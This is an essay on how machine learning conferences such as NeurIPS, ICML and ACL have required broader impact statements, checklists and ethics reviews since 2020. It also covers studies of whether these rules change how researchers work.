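Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to see whether authors emphasised the positive. Words like "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words like "negative" 3.6 times. Words for strengths appeared 1.3 times and words for limitations 0.6 times. As the team acknowledged, this is a crude proxy. An author can say that a technique could help hospitals without using any of the listed words, and "positive" and "negative" are also technical terms in machine learning.

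Closer reading supports the result, however. Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted a sample of 300 statements by theme and looked at how specific and certain the authors were, what kinds of impact they mentioned and what they recommended for mitigating harm. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of the findings, some authors left out negative impacts, some declared that there were none, some mentioned them only briefly, and others wrote only about effects on their own technical field. Bias was a theme in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21% and privacy in 19%. The environment came up in 10%, although the organisers had considered asking every author about carbon. Labour came up in 6%, although lost jobs and badly paid crowdwork were among the main examples in the 2018 proposal.

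Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, read the statements in 35 accepted papers that were online before the conference. Some authors treated any technical advance as a benefit to society, or used the statement as a "sales pitch". Some called a system "secure" or "reliable" without saying for whom. Others passed the responsibility on, for instance by writing that good or bad effects depended on "the motivation of the users". One team weighed the risks of its work against the unrelated benefits of foundational research in general, and another wrote that if its method failed it would confuse engineers but have no negative consequences for society. The study doesn't show how common these problems were, because the researchers didn't count them and authors who post early may not be typical.

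Boyarskaya and colleagues also questioned the assumption that general-purpose work has no particular consequences, a view the organisers had more or less endorsed in the FAQ. For example, researchers first developed generic sentiment classifiers, programs that judge whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, to assess product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent.

In better statements, authors considered effects on several groups of people, admitted that they couldn't foresee everything, or recommended working with experts in the area where someone might use their method. In one paper, the authors warned that their work could hurt people who earn money by annotating data online, which was the sort of disclosure the twelve had asked for. A few authors also considered whether a remedy might do harm.

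The text of these statements can't show whether anyone changed their research. Authors have finished the project by the time they submit a paper, as Prunkl and colleagues point out, so a thoughtful statement may describe work they would have done anyway. Any change would show up in the projects people chose next, or in the ones they dropped and never wrote up. The studies also don't compare these papers with ones from before 2020, so they can't show how many authors discussed harms without a rule.

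### How authors went about it

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), who worked at Element AI, a company in Montreal, surveyed researchers for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. They circulated the anonymous online survey through research mailing lists, Slack channels and social media, and got 50 responses, 37 of them from people who had submitted to NeurIPS. The sample was small and self-selected, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

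Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside their team. More than three quarters believed that reviewers had ignored it, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. Two hours was probably a sensible amount of time, given what the organisers had promised about rejections. 92% of respondents said that examples of other statements would have helped, though examples might also have encouraged copying.

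Of the respondents, 44% thought "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement and 56% didn't. Some felt unqualified to write about the subject, and one remarked, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Some supporters said the most valuable part was having to think the question through. These few comments, from people who already approved of the rule, are the closest thing in the four studies to evidence that it affected how researchers think.

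## What replaced the statement, and how the idea spread

NeurIPS required a separate broader impact statement in 2020 only. In February 2021, Prunkl and colleagues compared the requirement with older ways of making researchers consider harm and warned that it could easily fail. The NeurIPS organisers announced a replacement a month later.

### What was wrong with the statement

The main weakness was that conferences review finished work, while IRBs and funders examine a project before it starts, when the researchers can still change it. The NeurIPS rule was broader than IRB or funder review, though, because it covered both later consequences and harms.

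An earlier British experiment suggests that good timing isn't enough. A research council asked nanoscientists applying for a grant to list the possible environmental, health and societal effects of their work. Prunkl and colleagues report that very few applicants addressed environmental effects and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who looked beyond minor risks had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

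Prunkl and colleagues still saw possible benefits. Authors know their methods better than anyone and might spot risks early enough for policymakers to act. Their statements could show where the field agreed about a danger and where it didn't, and the habit of writing them might lead some researchers to choose different projects. But shallow statements could also give readers a false sense of security, or lead researchers to treat ethics as a paragraph to add at the end. The UK's national research funder had dropped the separate impact section from its application forms for a similar reason, because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

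The team's remedies covered transparency, guidance, incentives and deliberation. It said organisers should explain what the statements were for and how reviewers would use them, and give authors examples, training and access to ethics experts. They could offer prizes for good statements and encourage authors to cite them. They should also publish data on the results and let the community debate whether to keep the rule. The incentives look like the weakest part, since few authors would win a prize but all of them face deadline pressure.

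Jessica Hullman made a related argument three years later in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). Hullman saw a contradiction in assuming both that the consequences of research are hard to see without careful reflection and that people who have never considered them can describe them well. Hullman thought a few sentences, possibly added at the last minute, were unlikely to cover the subject adequately, and suggested that authors instead discuss impacts in the related work section, where they compare their paper with earlier research, and cite existing critical studies. Authors already know how to find and cite papers, and they often write that section early. The idea partly revives the 2018 proposal's demand for references, which NeurIPS had left out.

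One commenter replied that authors would copy the same few critical citations from paper to paper, whether or not the citations were any good. The commenter also asked for evidence that impact statements had ever had any effect, and suggested exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers from the requirement and comparing the two groups a year later. This would be a much better test than reading the statements, although it would be hard to measure the harm a paper did within a year.

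### The checklist

The 2021 programme chairs dropped the compulsory section and put societal impact into a list of questions that also covered reproducibility, limitations and research ethics. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains why. After reading the previous year's author survey and consulting researchers, the chairs had concluded that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility.

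Every author had to complete the checklist, answering each question with yes, no or "n/a". They could add a short justification and point to the relevant part of the paper. The chairs suggested that authors consider negative impacts such as disinformation, surveillance, the environmental cost of training huge models, and harms to fairness, privacy and security. Authors could put this discussion wherever it fitted best. Unlike in 2020, it counted towards the page limit, so it took up space that they could use for another experiment. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine.

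The chairs told authors that they could answer "no" to some questions without having their papers rejected for it. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answered "no" when the checklist asked whether it discussed both positive and negative impacts. The explanation given was that it briefly mentioned one benefit, reducing the misuse of statistical tests, and "did not address any negative societal impacts". This is an honest answer, and the paper may have no harms worth discussing. But its authors didn't have to argue that, and under the 2018 proposal a reviewer could have asked them to.

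Beygelzimer and colleagues named "ACM's guidance on reporting negative impacts" as one of their inspirations. They probably meant the Academy's post, although it was never official ACM guidance. The influence of Prunkl's team is easier to establish, because *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) cited them among the people who had asked for more structure and transparency. The guidelines also included the first published criteria for ethics review.

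### Ethics review from 2021 to 2023

The ethics review continued separately from the checklist. A technical reviewer or area chair who is worried about a paper flags it on the review form. Ethics reviewers then comment, the authors can respond, and the technical reviewers and area chair consider the comments. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases.

In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers sent all flagged papers to ethics reviewers, including those likely to fail on technical grounds, because they wanted the process to educate authors. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reported that reviewers had flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, about 3%, and that the conference had recruited 105 ethics reviewers. The ethics reviewers mostly asked for more discussion, and sometimes for new experiments or a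 different dataset. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because they thought its authors couldn't make the necessary changes in time.

Reviewers rarely agreed on which papers to flag for ethics review. As part of a wider experiment, the organisers gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

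The ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other in about 26% of cases where two of them read the same paper, and in about 35% both found no ethical issue. Late in the process, the chairs had to search the submissions for keywords to find unflagged papers that dealt with surveillance or used withdrawn datasets. These problems also apply to the 2018 proposal, which relied on ordinary reviewers to decide which harms an author could reasonably have been expected to discuss.

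*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (2022), by Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, reports that reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track that year. The reviewers hadn't specified a problem for 115 of these, so the chairs checked each one by hand and found no apparent issue in 103. In the datasets and benchmarks track, reviewers flagged 81 papers, and 31 had confirmed issues. The ethics chairs considered the issues in four of these papers serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

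*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (2023) reports that reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions, or 3.8%, and that 396 people signed up as ethics reviewers. The chairs compared this rate with 4.4% in 2022 and took the fall as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They counted 474 flagged papers for 2022, but the figures published that year add up to 500. Most of the fall came from the datasets track, where the rate dropped from 25% to 11%. In the main track it dropped only from 3.5% to 3.2%, and the chairs had just started requiring reviewers there to name a specific concern, which probably prevented some careless flags.

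### The Code of Ethics and the rules in 2026

The clearest link between NeurIPS policy and the Academy is in the conference's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*. In the introduction, the organisers quoted the 2018 post, one of only three references, when they wrote that researchers could no longer take "a net positive impact on the world" for granted. They also asked reviewers to consider whether automation could threaten people's livelihoods, a danger the post had illustrated with home-care robots.

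In April 2023 NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics, which Bengio, Luccioni and Raji introduced in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*. The code lists harms to consider and sets rules for how authors conduct their research. Authors who hire crowdworkers must pay them at least the local minimum hourly rate. Authors who create a dataset about real people should ask those people for consent or explain why they couldn't. Nobody should use a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it.

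In the code, NeurIPS also refuses research meant primarily to make weapons more lethal, and prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity. The twelve had been concerned about crowdworkers' pay, so they would presumably have welcomed the first of these rules. But they wanted conferences to publish harmful research if its authors were honest about the harm, and the code rules out some of that research.

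The conference's current *Main Track Handbook* (2026) requires authors to complete the checklist but not to include a section called "broader impacts". They should still consider negative impacts, and can discuss them anywhere within the nine-page limit. Reviewers can ask for an ethics review if they have major concerns about human subjects, privacy, data quality, security, discrimination, deception, the environment or human rights. In the *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (2026), the ethics chairs described the review as advisory and rejection as rare.

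However, the organisers have made it easier for ordinary reviewers to act on a missing discussion of harm. In the handbook, they give "unaddressed ethical considerations" as an example of a reason for the lowest score. They also say that reviewers needn't consult an ethics expert when a paper doesn't discuss possible harmful uses of its method, and that such a paper might need to be revised or even rejected. In this respect the 2026 rules are closer to the Academy's proposal than the 2020 rules were, although the organisers still tell reviewers to reward candour and say that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject.

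### Rules at other conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has the rule most like the original NeurIPS statement, and clearly borrowed it. Its *2026 Call For Papers* requires a separate statement of a paper's "potential broader impact", outside the page limit. It describes the statement in the same words that NeurIPS used in 2020 and refers authors to a guide written for NeurIPS that year.

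If a paper's consequences are already well known in machine learning, authors can copy ICML's two-sentence statement that there are many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers encourage authors to consider whether they have more to say, since the statement will be visible if a reviewer flags the paper for ethics review. As at NeurIPS, the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. Under ICML's *Research Ethics* standards, adapted from the NeurIPS code, authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work. They don't have to deal fully with speculative uses of general-purpose methods.

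Other organisers have made the statement optional. In 2024 the organisers of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency encouraged authors to include an "adverse impact statement", according to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2025). The organisers argued that researchers who work on ethical problems should also consider the harms of their own research.

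Conferences on language processing use both checklists and ethics reviews. In 2020 the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) was about to start rejecting papers on ethical grounds, Quartz reported. The following year reviewers for NAACL, the North American conference in the field, sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers (8%) to its ethics committee, well over twice the NeurIPS rate that year. The programme chairs reported in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* that they made acceptance conditional for seven papers, mostly asking for clarification about research on human subjects. In *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) counted 391 flagged papers for 2024. They thought 75 needed a full review, and their committee recommended rejecting four.

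ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for these conferences, made a checklist on responsible research compulsory in December 2021. Its organisers acknowledge basing it largely on the NeurIPS 2021 checklist, together with two earlier checklists from language processing. The Academy influenced it at most indirectly, through NeurIPS. The NeurIPS chairs had in turn drawn on NAACL's ethics questions when writing their own checklist.

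Conferences on networking and security have rules that look similar but have a different history. In 2015, three years before the Academy's post, the networking conference ACM SIGCOMM considered a paper on internet censorship. The researchers had tested which websites were blocked by using the browsers of thousands of people around the world without their knowledge or consent. Prunkl and colleagues describe how the programme committee argued for a long time, then published the paper with a statement at the top about its ethical problems.

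The SIGCOMM dispute was about how researchers had treated people during a study, whereas the twelve were mainly worried about what would happen after publication. The interview study *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) describes current practice at security and privacy conferences. Some of these conferences reserve the right to reject a paper if its authors haven't shown that they dealt properly with ethical and legal concerns, and interviewees generally considered this power essential. These rules resemble the 2018 proposal in using peer review, but there is no reason to credit the Academy with them.

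### Do the rules change research?

Authors often treat checklists as a formality. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined the 23-question checklists of 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, which the organisers published alongside the papers. It found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. When authors should have explained a "no" answer, 44.9% of the explanations were poor, often very short or missing. In about 6% of checklists, the answer to a general question contradicted the answer to a more specific one.

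By comparison, only 10% of accepted NeurIPS papers had opted out of the 2020 statement. The two figures measure different things at different conferences, so they don't prove that checklists are worse. But ticking a box is easier than writing a paragraph. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count and closer scrutiny of the answers on risk. They also assume that no author should dismiss the risks, which seems too strict for a paper on the grammar of a dead language.

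*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines what authors do after a reviewer raises an ethical concern. The team studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Of 47,893 submissions, 2,498 had an ethics flag, and 1,857 of those were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later public versions of these 1,857 papers and read each possible match. They kept 446 and compared the old and new versions for changes related to the concern.

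| Change in the later version | Papers |
|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 |
| Mainly a change in wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| Change in methods, procedures or both | 76 |

In 83% of cases, the authors did not change the research itself. In the other 17%, they took steps such as removing identifying details, restricting access to data, adding safety evaluations or obtaining IRB approval.

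Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions once the paper was rejected. In most cases only one reviewer raised the ethical concern. The team invited 25 authors to be interviewed, and three accepted. One said reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

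The 83% probably makes ethics flags look less effective than they are. Some flags are mistaken, as the NeurIPS figures show, and don't warrant any changes. The study leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes to satisfy reviewers, and it could easily miss projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. It also doesn't compare ethics flags with technical criticism, which authors may ignore just as often after a rejection. But some of the 76 teams that changed their research may have done so for unrelated reasons. The study is good evidence that a flag on a finished paper seldom leads to new methods in the next version, but it can't show whether the prospect of a flag affects how researchers plan their projects.

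Researchers at companies have further reasons to put the question off. Deng and colleagues, one of whom had helped introduce the NeurIPS checklist, interviewed 25 of them at several firms. They found that four things affected whether researchers considered the effects of their work: their relationship with product teams, a company culture that favours speed, misconceptions about societal impact, and a lack of support. With these researchers and 16 specialists, they designed a template for assessing impacts and tried it with 15 interns for a week. They found strengths and limitations in the template, but a week is too short to show whether it changes which projects researchers choose.

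In 2020 a group at Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review. According to Deng and colleagues, it requires researchers to consider a project's ethical and social effects before they can receive funding. The twelve had also wanted applicants to discuss harms when seeking grants. Whether the Academy's post influenced Stanford is undocumented, but Luccioni and colleagues wrote that Stanford, Microsoft and DeepMind had all cited the NeurIPS ethics review as an impetus for their own internal reviews.

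Nishi and colleagues want conferences to move in the same direction by requiring a short ethics submission before the full paper. They also recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that a concern is not lost if the next reviewers miss it.
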